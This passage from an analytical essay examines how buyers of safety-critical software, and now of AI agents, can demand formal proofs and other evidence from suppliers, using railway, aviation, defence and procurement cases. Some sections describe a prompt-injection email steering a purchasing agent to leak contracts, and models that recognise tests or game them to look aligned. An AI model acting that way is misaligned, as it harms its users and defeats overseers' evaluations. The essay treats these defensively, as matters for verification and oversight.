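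Aviation regulators deal with proof more directly. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, sets objectives for airborne software. The more serious a failure would be, the more objectives apply, and the strictest level, A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A developer agrees a plan with the certification authority, then supplies evidence for each objective, usually from reviews and tests.

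A supplement published at the same time, DO-333, explains when formal analysis can serve as that evidence. "Credit" means that if a developer proves that code meets a detailed requirement, the authority can accept the proof for an objective the developer would otherwise have met by testing. A developer that prefers testing can ignore DO-333. Under the previous edition of the main standard, DO-178B of 1992, formal methods counted as an "alternative method", and each developer had to make its own case for them.

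To receive credit, the developer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and a method that never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must also justify every assumption. If proof replaces tests, the developer must find another way to show what test coverage measurements would have shown, for example that the program contains no code without a purpose. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary.

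A little algebra shows why credit matters to a supplier. Let P be the cost of the proof, R the cost of the rework it avoids by finding errors early, and T the cost of the tests it replaces. The proof pays for itself if

P < R, when it is only an additional check

P < R + T, when it earns credit

SafeCap's users still have to do all the usual testing, as was the case on the first line and for Siemens's engineers in Britain. If proof is mandatory, the supplier has to do it whatever it costs, and will probably raise its price to cover any loss.

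R can be large by itself where regulators make testing expensive. Lockheed wrote the mission computer software for its C130J transport aircraft in SPARK, a programming language designed to be unambiguous, from a specification in a precise tabular notation. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, says that development cost a quarter of what Lockheed had expected. The saving came from the testing that DO-178B required at Level A, mainly because the engineers rarely had to fix a bug and retest. This was years before DO-333. Amey worked for Praxis, a company that sold formal development, so he was not a neutral source.

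Airbus also used formal proof without a mandate. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool called Astrée that automatically proved that flight-control software for the A340 and A380 had no run-time errors, such as calculations that overflow.

Credit lets the supplier decide whether to do a proof, and the supplier counts only its own costs. A railway operator may benefit from a proof each time it alters a station over 40 years, but neither R nor T includes that benefit. Credit will therefore produce less proof than a long-term owner would want. On the other hand, nobody has to do a proof whose cost exceeds its benefit, and the authority does not have to defend a particular method.

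The European railway standard gives less away, because it lets proof replace static analysis but not the running of the program.

The US Federal Aviation Administration needed a specification for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. According to Amey, an industry group tried to write one in English but gave up because the function was too complex. The administration instead adopted a formal specification by researchers at the University of California, Irvine. Reviewers and manufacturers who were not experts in the notation could use it. The regulator thus provided one formal specification for all manufacturers and let each choose how to build the product.

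### Def Stan 00-55

In April 1991, the UK Ministry of Defence issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment*, which required contractors to specify and design such software with formal methods and to support the design with proofs. The full standard, issued in August 1997, covered "safety related" software more generally. It specified that development methods "shall include" formal specification and design, along with structured design, static analysis and testing, but allowed less rigour where the software was less critical to safety.

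The defence industry objected from the start. Amey remembers a launch event where company representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" but offered no other way to improve software. He blames what he calls the guru effect, in which a company with poor methods depends on a few brilliant people who can make them work, and its managers ask those same people whether to change the methods.

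Amey cites SHOLIS as evidence that the interim standard was practical. The system shows a ship's crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe in the current wind and sea. The developers specified it in Z, wrote it in SPARK and proved that the code matched the specification, but they did not prove that the code always finishes running. Proofs about the specification exposed many subtle flaws before anyone had written code. Proof eliminated more errors per hour of work than unit testing. Nobody had reported an error in sea trials or early service.

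A few problems did turn up late, in areas the formal specification left out. For example, Z cannot express the requirement that the system keep working while someone replaces its circuit boards. SHOLIS shows that a contractor could comply with the standard on one system without exorbitant cost. It is much weaker evidence that a contractor could do so for an entire combat aircraft, or for equipment that the ministry wanted to buy ready-made from abroad.

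Amey disagrees with Woodcock and colleagues about whether industry had good reason to resist formal methods. Amey writes that the available evidence favours them and that companies reject them without analysing their merits. Woodcock and colleagues, also specialists in the field, found that few authors thought anyone had made a convincing business case for the methods. They cite complaints of overselling and weaknesses in the figures claimed for earlier projects. Both sides could be right, because a method may save money even if nobody has measured the saving well enough to persuade a sceptic.

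The mandate ended in December 2004, when a new issue of another standard, Def Stan 00-56, replaced 00-55. It required a safety case that was "compelling, comprehensible and valid" but let the contractor choose the methods. This made it easier to buy existing products and to accept civil standards, and it made the contractor responsible for the argument. A contractor could still offer proof, but the ministry now had to judge whatever evidence the contractor submitted, which takes at least as much expertise as checking compliance with a rule.

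### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense had already tried to create a market for proved software in computer security. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for its cover, appeared in 1983 and was slightly revised in 1985. It sorted systems into seven classes, rising from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, "Verified Design". Government evaluators decided which class a product had reached.

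For class A1, a vendor had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the system's protection mechanisms, then show that the specification followed the model. It also had to use formal methods to search for covert channels, which are hidden ways of leaking information. The vendor needed only an informal argument that the code matched the specification. A1 therefore required less than Matra delivered for Météor, where the proof extended to the level from which a tool generated the code.

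Only a few products reached A1, the first being Honeywell's SCOMP in the mid-1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation built a secure system for its VAX computers, aiming for A1, but cancelled it in 1990. Steven Lipner, who led that work, later cited weak demand, export controls and slow development. Roger Schell, who helped write the criteria and whose company, Gemini, sold an A1 system, put more of the blame on the government for not buying the systems it had asked for.

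The wording of the criteria gives some support to each of them. An A1 system was "functionally equivalent" to a B3 system, so a customer paid more and waited longer for greater confidence but no new features. The government made a much lower class, C2, its general target for 1992. Vendors had to invest for years without an order, while computers quickly went out of date. RATP, by comparison, had a line to open, had chosen a supplier and was helping to pay for the tool. By about 2000 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, had replaced the Orange Book. Its top level still calls for formal verification, and few products attempt it.

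A customer's specific order could succeed where a general rating had not. Mondex, an electronic-cash company, commissioned Praxis to build the system that issued certificates for its smart cards, to the highest level of the European security criteria of the time. The two companies agreed to use the formal specification to settle any dispute about what the system should do. Amey explains that this let Praxis offer a warranty to correct any departure from the specification at its own expense. Praxis had to correct 0.04 faults per thousand lines of code. Mondex itself later maintained the formal specification.

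### Conditions for a buyer's demand to work

These cases and RATP's suggest seven conditions that help a buyer who demands proof, although for each condition there is also a case that suggests otherwise.

| Condition | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Few buyers, with repeat orders | Alstom built a tool to stay eligible for Network Rail's future projects | The Ministry of Defence also bought repeatedly, and its mandate lapsed |
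| Long service life | Network Rail paid to have interlockings already in service checked | Military equipment lasts for decades, which did not save Def Stan 00-55 |
| Narrow and stable specification | Siemens gave up in 2001 for lack of precise requirements | TCAS II was too complex to specify in English, yet a formal specification worked |
| Staff able to judge proofs | RATP's laboratory could question its suppliers' evidence | New York City Transit's engineers checked assumptions and left the proofs to ClearSy |
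| Affordable tools | SafeCap checks a large interlocking in minutes | SHOLIS succeeded with far weaker tools and computers |
| Legal backing | Aviation authorities accept proof in place of some tests | RATP obtained proofs under a standard that let suppliers avoid them |
| Willingness to reject | Network Rail turned down most of the tools it was offered | Siemens found B cheaper overall, so it had its own reason to use it |

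About ten cases are too few to show which of the seven conditions matter most, because seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways. RATP had most of the conditions at once, so the effect of its laboratory cannot be separated from that of its repeat orders. The selection is also skewed. Woodcock and colleagues gathered questionnaires on 54 projects that they knew had used formal techniques, and they call their sample "highly biased". A buyer that asked for proof, received no bids and quietly dropped the idea would be unlikely to appear in any survey.

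The case for precise requirements is somewhat stronger than the rest because Siemens offers roughly a before-and-after comparison. It failed in 2001 and later succeeded with tools from the same vendor, after its engineers had learned to write exact requirements. The tools had also improved by then, so the comparison can't fully separate the two effects. But Siemens faced ambiguous requirements again on the metro contract, when the tools were mature, and Duggan still ranked such requirements as the biggest problem on any project.

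Legal backing seems a weaker condition on its own. Def Stan 00-55 was contractually binding wherever the ministry applied it, and the Orange Book had the authority of the world's largest military buyer, but neither gave suppliers a dependable reason to invest. In the Orange Book's case, the department could have given them one by ordering A1 systems regularly and refusing lower classes where its own rules called for A1.

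A buyer's willingness to reject a product depends on having an alternative. Network Rail could threaten to stop buying SSI-based products because other interlockings were on the market. It also kept its request small enough to deliver, asking for a check on one kind of error that had already caused unsafe failures. A buyer without a laboratory like RATP's could start by asking for a check on a single dangerous fault that suppliers cannot dismiss as hypothetical, then require checks on more properties as each contract comes up for renewal.

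## What an AI buyer could ask a supplier to prove

Suppose a company licenses an AI agent to order its office supplies. The agent reads requests from staff, compares prices, places orders and sometimes writes a small program to sort invoices. The company is an AI buyer, an organisation that buys or licenses an AI system from a supplier and uses it. It might want proof that the model behind the agent behaves well, that the payment software stops the agent from overspending, and that the programs the agent writes do their job. The payment software is similar enough to an interlocking that the railway methods would work almost unchanged. Code written by AI can now come with a proof, though somebody has to check what it proves. For the model itself, suppliers can offer only partial proof that it behaves well.

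### Why nobody can write "safe" as a formula

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training process, rather than the developers, sets the parameters by adjusting them until the model gives good answers to a great many examples.

Engineers can write "points do not move under a train" because an interlocking has one variable for the command and another for the occupied track. A model has no known variable that is true whenever an order is foolish or a piece of advice is harmful. The buyer could try to get round this by using a second network, J, to judge the first one, f, and asking for proof that

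J(x, f(x)) = acceptable, for every input x

This statement is precise, but it only moves the difficulty into J. If J wrongly accepts a harmful answer, that answer counts as safe by definition.

A text of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), each chosen from 100,000 possibilities, can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. An interlocking also has far too many potential states to check one by one, but SafeCap can prove its properties in minutes because engineers wrote its logic as separate rules, few of which affect any given set of points. Training does not leave behind rules that engineers can read, and this is a bigger obstacle to proof than the number of possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) calls the lack of readable rules a fundamental challenge for certification, and looks for a way forward in automata, simple abstract machines whose mathematics is well understood.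 *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of changes in meaning. Most of the defences that suppliers build into language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantees.

### What neural network verification reaches

Researchers can prove some properties of smaller networks. The most common one is local robustness. Take an image x that the network f classifies correctly. The tool has to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel alters the answer:

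|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i ⇒ class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

It does this by calculating what range of values each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = a + b

The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can take any value from 0 to 1, so a proof based on the ranges alone fails because they allow an output of 2. But a and b are never both positive, which the tool can show by splitting the problem at x = 0. In each half, one neuron is stuck at 0, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds. Each neuron that the tool has to split can double the number of cases, so splitting n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases.

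*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between such tools. Seven teams finished the contest, which had 25 sets of problems and a limit of six hours per set. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the tool supplied a counterexample that worked on the real network. A buyer choosing between proof tools could copy both the penalty for wrong answers and the counterexample rule.

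One set of problems uses ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has about 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can write safety properties for it. For example, they could require that the network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Another set uses VGG16, an image classifier with roughly 138 million parameters, but fewer than half the teams voted to include it in the main contest. The usual property for an image classifier covers small changes to one picture, so a proof about one picture does not extend to another.

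The winning tool accepts transformers, the kind of network behind language models, so the type of network doesn't prevent it from verifying them. Another tool, NNV, can handle larger networks with a statistical method, but this gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification "an open problem". In October 2026, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* still described the main proof techniques as applicable only to small networks, but predicted that individual properties of models with billions of parameters would become provable.

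A buyer of a small network with a few physical inputs can therefore reasonably ask for proof of a particular property, but the company using an agent to buy office supplies can't, because no robustness proof would show whether the agent orders sensibly.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A developer would supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a proof that others can check. In its probabilistic form, the guarantee would be

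P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ δ

for some very small δ. ClearSy's proof of Octys had much the same structure, with trains and radio delays as the world model. The developer need not analyse the whole network either. It can let the network propose a plan and carry the plan out only if the verifier approves it.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argue that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. They therefore want developers to bear the burden of demonstrating that systems above some threshold of risk or capability are safe. They also argue that systems with a safety guarantee could remain competitive with those without one.

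Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replies that a proof is about symbols, not the world they stand for. Many of the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complex to model accurately. On this view, the guarantee would be worth little even if the verifier worked perfectly.

Both sides accept that a proof is only as reliable as its world model. They disagree about how accurate a model people can write for the tasks that matter, and the answer probably depends on the task. Railways offer some evidence for each view. ClearSy's proof for the Flushing line in New York even allowed for human drivers, but trains move along a track, and the operator's engineers still had to confirm each assumption. An account balance is easier to model than a railway. People's responses to persuasive advice would be far harder,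 and nobody has a model of them that could support a proof. AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2024, which helps with the verifier, but people still have to judge whether the world model is true.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to estimate a model's rate of catastrophic failure instead of seeking a proof. Testing has the same limit as Météor's service record, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion uses takes about three billion tests without a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of inferring the rate from the model's internal structure, without observing any failures. Researchers would watch the structure form during training, use it to improve the estimate, and then train the model to lower the estimated risk.

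The mathematics is at an early stage. ARC conjectures that for any calculation with a random input, some method that uses the calculation's structure can estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling. ARC had hoped to prove a stronger conjecture, that a structural method can always keep the cumulative squared error finite. Sampling's cumulative error is infinite, because its squared error after n samples falls in proportion to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports success in several cases, such as estimating how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. It also reports a counterexample to the stronger conjecture, which an unreleased OpenAI model found. The counterexample does not refute the weaker conjecture, but a buyer cannot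 yet write a failure rate obtained this way into a contract.

### A spending cap that can be proved

It is much easier to prove things about the software around a model than about the model itself. Suppose the purchasing agent may spend £1,000 a month and has already spent £300. It submits two £400 orders at almost the same moment. The payment software checks each order against the recorded total before taking the money, so both orders can pass and bring the month's spending to £1,100.

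| Step | What the software does | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the desk order: 300 + 400 = 700, within the cap | £300 |
| 2 | Checks the printer order: 300 + 400 = 700, within the cap | £300 |
| 3 | Pays for the desk | £700 |
| 4 | Pays for the printer | **£1,100** |

By the time the software pays for the printer, the total it used in the check is out of date. The program that moved points using the previous cycle's reading had the same weakness. A tester who submits one order, waits, and then submits the other will see the software correctly refuse the second, because 700 + 400 is over the cap. The two checks and two payments can occur in six sequences, and the software overspends in four of them. A check and a payment may be only milliseconds apart, so ordinary tests could easily miss all four.

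The safety property is

always (spent ≤ 1000)

A model checker explores all six orders and returns one of the bad ones as a counterexample. The usual repair is to set the money aside during the check, in a single step that no other order can interrupt. Let "reserved" be the total of all orders that the software has approved but not yet paid. The new rules are:

- Approve an order of £x only if x > 0 and spent + reserved + x ≤ 1000, and add x to reserved.
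- To pay for an approved order, subtract x from reserved and add it to spent.
- To cancel an approved order, subtract x from reserved.

The software may pay or cancel each approved order only once. An engineer can now prove by induction that

spent + reserved ≤ 1000 and reserved ≥ 0

Approval keeps the sum of spent and reserved money within £1,000, because it is allowed only if the new sum would be within that limit. Payment moves money from reserved to spent, which leaves the sum unchanged, and cancellation lowers it. Since reserved is never negative, spent can never exceed £1,000. The original property, which limits only spent, is too weak to prove by induction on its own. It holds with £900 spent and £400 reserved, but paying the reserved £400 would bring spent to £1,300.

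The condition x > 0 prevents the agent from entering a credit note as an order for −£500. Without it, such an entry would reduce reserved to −£500, and with £300 spent, the software would then approve an order for £1,200. If an engineer left the condition out, the proof of reserved ≥ 0 would fail.

The proof makes no assumption about the model. It holds if the model is careless, if an attacker has taken control of it, or if the supplier replaces it with a new version next month. It does rely on assumptions about everything else:

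- Every payment goes through this software, so the agent has no other card.
- The shop charges the amount approved, including tax and delivery.
- The database really does carry out each approval as one step.
- The agent cannot change the cap or reset the total.

The property also leaves out most of what the company cares about. The agent could satisfy it and still spend the remaining £700 on cartridges that fit none of the company's printers. The company can narrow the possibilities with a list of approved sellers, or with a rule that a person must confirm anything above £200, and an engineer can prove that the software enforces both. Such rules work because the software can check a seller against the list, but it has nowhere to look up whether the office needs the cartridges.

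Permission checks are provable in the same way and have a similar gap. An outsider might send the agent an email containing an instruction to forward the company's contracts. The agent has permission to read contracts and to send email, so every check passes. A stronger property would be

has_read_outside_text ⇒ ¬send_outside

The software can track this with one true-or-false value, so the proof is feasible. But the agent could then no longer answer a seller's question about a delivery. Someone at the company has to decide whether to give up the proof or the agent's ability to answer such questions.

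### Code that arrives with its own proof

If the supplier used AI to write the payment software, it could also use AI to write the proof. People used to write such proofs by hand, at great expense. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to write proofs, and a small core program checks each step. The line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs can be wordy. The company Math Inc. later cut one of its AI-written proofs from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

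There are results for practical software too. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in a talk from May 2026, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in the language C, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved a theorem about it:

size(data) < 1 GiB ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

In words, decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level. In an earlier talk, de Moura stressed that the AI had no special training in theorem proving. A larger test has since begun. De Moura told an audience in Paris that the messaging service Signal and two partners had announced a project in April 2026 to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it.

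The zlib theorem is a strong result about data loss, but two programs that simply copied their input would also satisfy it. It does not require the compressed file to be smaller, another company's software to be able to read it, or the program to respond safely to a damaged file. The test suite presumably covers some of this. A buyer who heard only that the library was "proved correct" would not know which properties still depended on tests.

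AI-written mathematics has the same problem on a larger scale. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, begins with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it. A failed proof therefore tends to reveal a specification that demands too much. Demanding too little is the more dangerous mistake for a buyer, because the proof still succeeds.

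In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an AI model. By Xena's count, 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. In one case it proves a corollary rather than the main result, which settles a question open since 1960. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a customer who saw "includes Lean proof" on a delivery note could easily assume that it did.

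Reading the statement can be a large job. The AI company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Proofs about business software also depend on definitions. An AI could validly prove that "spent" never exceeds £1,000 while defining "spent" to count only orders that have already arrived.

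In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but fear that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. For a buyer, the main risk of haste is letting one AI write the code, the specification and the proof. SACEM showed the value of writing the specification separately from the code. The buyer should either write the specification or pay someone other than the supplier to write it, then test it on deliberately faulty programs.

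The buyer should also run the proof itself. Lean had a soundness bug (an error that could make it accept a false proof) in 2026, but people can export its proofs and check them with a separate program, as RATP does with its proof logs. The blog's author ran Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The computer soon ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. Software for an office purchasing agent should need far less, but the buyer and supplier can agree in the contract who provides the machine.

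### Evidence where proof is out of reach

The buyer has to rely on weaker evidence for the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the main kinds a supplier can produce.

| Evidence | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Low rates of known kinds of misbehaviour | The model may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Monitoring during training and use | Knowledge of what the model does in real work | The monitor misses some incidents, and others come to light only after the harm |
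| Adversarial audits, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour | Confidence that skilled attackers failed within a given time | Others may succeed with more time or a new idea |

A relay works the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but an AI model might behave differently if it recognises a test. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has raised this problem repeatedly. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, it disagreed mainly because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the published tests. She also argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify.

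Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly answers that complaint. It sets out numbered claims about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. But its conclusions are judgements such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it is hard to say what result would falsify them. The claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely rests on four arguments, each with a weaker conclusion of its own. Together they support the stronger claim only if they do not share a flaw, and a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could undermine several of them at once.

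In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

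The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Deeper access does not guarantee that a buyer learns more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

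This is probably about the best public evidence that exists for any leading model, and it is far weaker than the evidence RATP requires for an interlocking. It also goes out of date quickly, because the argument that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe has to be made again for each more capable model. The proof of the spending cap, by contrast, still holds when the model changes. The report is also about catastrophes, so even a flawless one would give the company no evidence about how the model would handle buying printer cartridges.

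The company's own records are more useful for that. It could replay 1,000 past requests through the agent, without labelling them as a test, and have the office manager check the resulting orders. If none contained a serious mistake, the company could be 95% confident that the agent would make one on fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. An error rate of 0.3% would be far too high for software that moves points, but it may well be good enough for office supplies, because the cap limits the loss and most shops take returns.

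## Whether AI buyers have the power and skill to insist

The company with the purchasing agent can repeat its test when the supplier changes the model, but only if the supplier warns it and keeps the old model running long enough. A buyer gets such terms by bargaining or by choosing another supplier. RATP bargained as one of a few customers for equipment that lasts decades. Most AI buyers have much less bargaining power. The US Department of Defense has more than most, and in 2026 it used that power to fight a supplier's restrictions on how its product could be used.

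### Seven conditions and three buyers

The seven conditions that help a buyer who demands proof apply quite differently to a national government, a large regulated company and a small firm on a standard subscription.

| Condition | National government | Bank or hospital group | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few buyers, with repeat orders | Partly: large repeat orders, but among many other customers | Weak unless it buys jointly | No |
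| Long service life | No for the model, yes for the software around it | The same | The same |
| Narrow and stable specification | Possible for one task | Possible for one task | Possible for one task |
| Staff able to judge evidence | Some, mostly outside the purchasing departments | Banks have staff who check financial models; hospitals have fewer | Rarely |
| Affordable tools | Yes, for the surrounding software | Yes, for the surrounding software | Free tools, but nobody to use them |
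| Legal backing | It can write its own rules | Strong for banks in the EU | Ordinary contract law |
| Willingness to reject | Yes, as the Pentagon showed | Only if it can still do the work another way | It can cancel, but the supplier will hardly notice |

The market is concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. OpenAI's own share had fallen from about half in 2023 to 27%, so business customers do switch suppliers. Buyers therefore have some influence as a group, but a single buyer has very little.

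Switching is technically easy if a buyer only has to send its requests to a different model. Testing whether the new model does the job takes longer, and suppliers force buyers to repeat that work often. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. That was 61 days' notice for a model that had been on sale for about 14 months. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tool on 30 November too, so customers who had built their tests there would also have to move them. A railway interlocking may run for 40 years, which gives the operator time to recover the cost of a proof.

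Standard terms also leave most of the risk with the customer. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms capped each company's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A firm paying £50 a month could recover at most about £600, even if the agent had caused much larger losses.

A company that resells a model has little more power than its customers. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. An early draft of new federal terms would have required the company to certify that its AI provider complied with all of them, but the company has a click-through contract with that provider and cannot negotiate it.

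Any of the three buyers can still write a precise specification, because that takes no bargaining power. The railway evidence is also strongest for this condition, because of Siemens's experience.

### What the US government requires

The US government has gone further than most buyers in making its demands binding. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House budget office (OMB), applies to tenders issued since the end of September 2025. Each contract must give the agency a right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. An agency that does its own evaluation must use test data it has defined itself, which should be as close as possible to real use and hidden from the supplier. The supplier must provide the access and time the evaluation needs.

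Hidden test data is a sensible demand, since a supplier that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. But the memorandum is weaker on model updates, because OMB only encourages agencies to require that suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies may also let the supplier do the testing, as long as they monitor it closely and get results that someone else could check. The rules exempt national security systems, the intelligence agencies and AI inside common products such as word processors.

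A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), M-26-04, requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The minimum evidence is the developer's acceptable use policy, a card summarising the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies should write the requirements so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Department of Energy (2026) guidance passes the requirements on to its purchasing staff.

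"Ideologically neutral" is much harder to turn into a testable property than "points do not move under a train". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for agencies across the federal government, largely dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" when it wrote its own contract clause, but suppliers must still provide documents and testing methods related to those principles if an agency asks.

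GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and it is the closest thing in AI to RATP's demands. Some of its terms would be useful to almost any buyer:

- Before a supplier replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor while the old model is still available, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- It must report a change that makes the system less truthful or weakens its safeguards within seven days of identifying it.
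- The agency may run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools for this.
- For an agent, the supplier must provide a summary of whatever intermediate steps the system records. The clause warns that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can also suspend the model at any time. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

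GSA conceded a good deal to reach a final text. It published two drafts, received more than 75 comments on the second, and faced objections from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The final text caps the supplier's share of the cost of removing a system at 25% of the order's value if the government ends the contract because of the supplier's failings. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the second draft also exempted suppliers from disclosing source code, model weights (the model's parameters) or trade secrets.

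Going without the weights probably matters little, because few agencies could learn anything from them. Source code matters more, because an agency would need the code of a payment system or permission check to run a proof on it, just as RATP's laboratory needs source code for its proofs. An agency that wants this kind of proof would have to negotiate access to the code separately.

The clause binds suppliers whose contracts include it. But they can demonstrate compliance by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting statements from them and documenting their own checks, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026). This is mostly paperwork unless an agency uses its right to test. The clause is less than two months old, and no agency is known to have published results from such a test.

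A reseller's obligations are weaker still. If the model's developer decides to retire it, the reseller only has to tell the buyer within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor.

The government's bargaining power shows most clearly in price. GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that federal agencies get a 40% discount with no minimum purchase.

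### What other buyers ask for

The European Commission publishes model contract clauses that public bodies can attach when they buy AI. The March 2025 edition has a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The full version covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and lets the buyer audit the supplier. The clauses are voluntary, and they leave liability, payment and acceptance to the main contract, so the buyer has to add its own right to reject a system that fails.

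Banks in the EU have stronger legal backing. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank must also have an exit plan that gives it time to move to another supplier. A bank can therefore tell an AI company that the law does not allow it to sign without these terms. The act covers only finance, so a hospital group cannot make this argument, and neither can a bank whose use of AI does not count as critical or important.

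Large companies negotiate in private, so their demands rarely become public. An exception came in April 2025, when Patrick Opet, head of security at JPMorganChase, told software suppliers in an open letter to put security ahead of new features. The letter concerned software services in general and did not set a contract term for AI.

| Source of the demand | Whom it binds | Who verifies compliance |
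|---|---|---|
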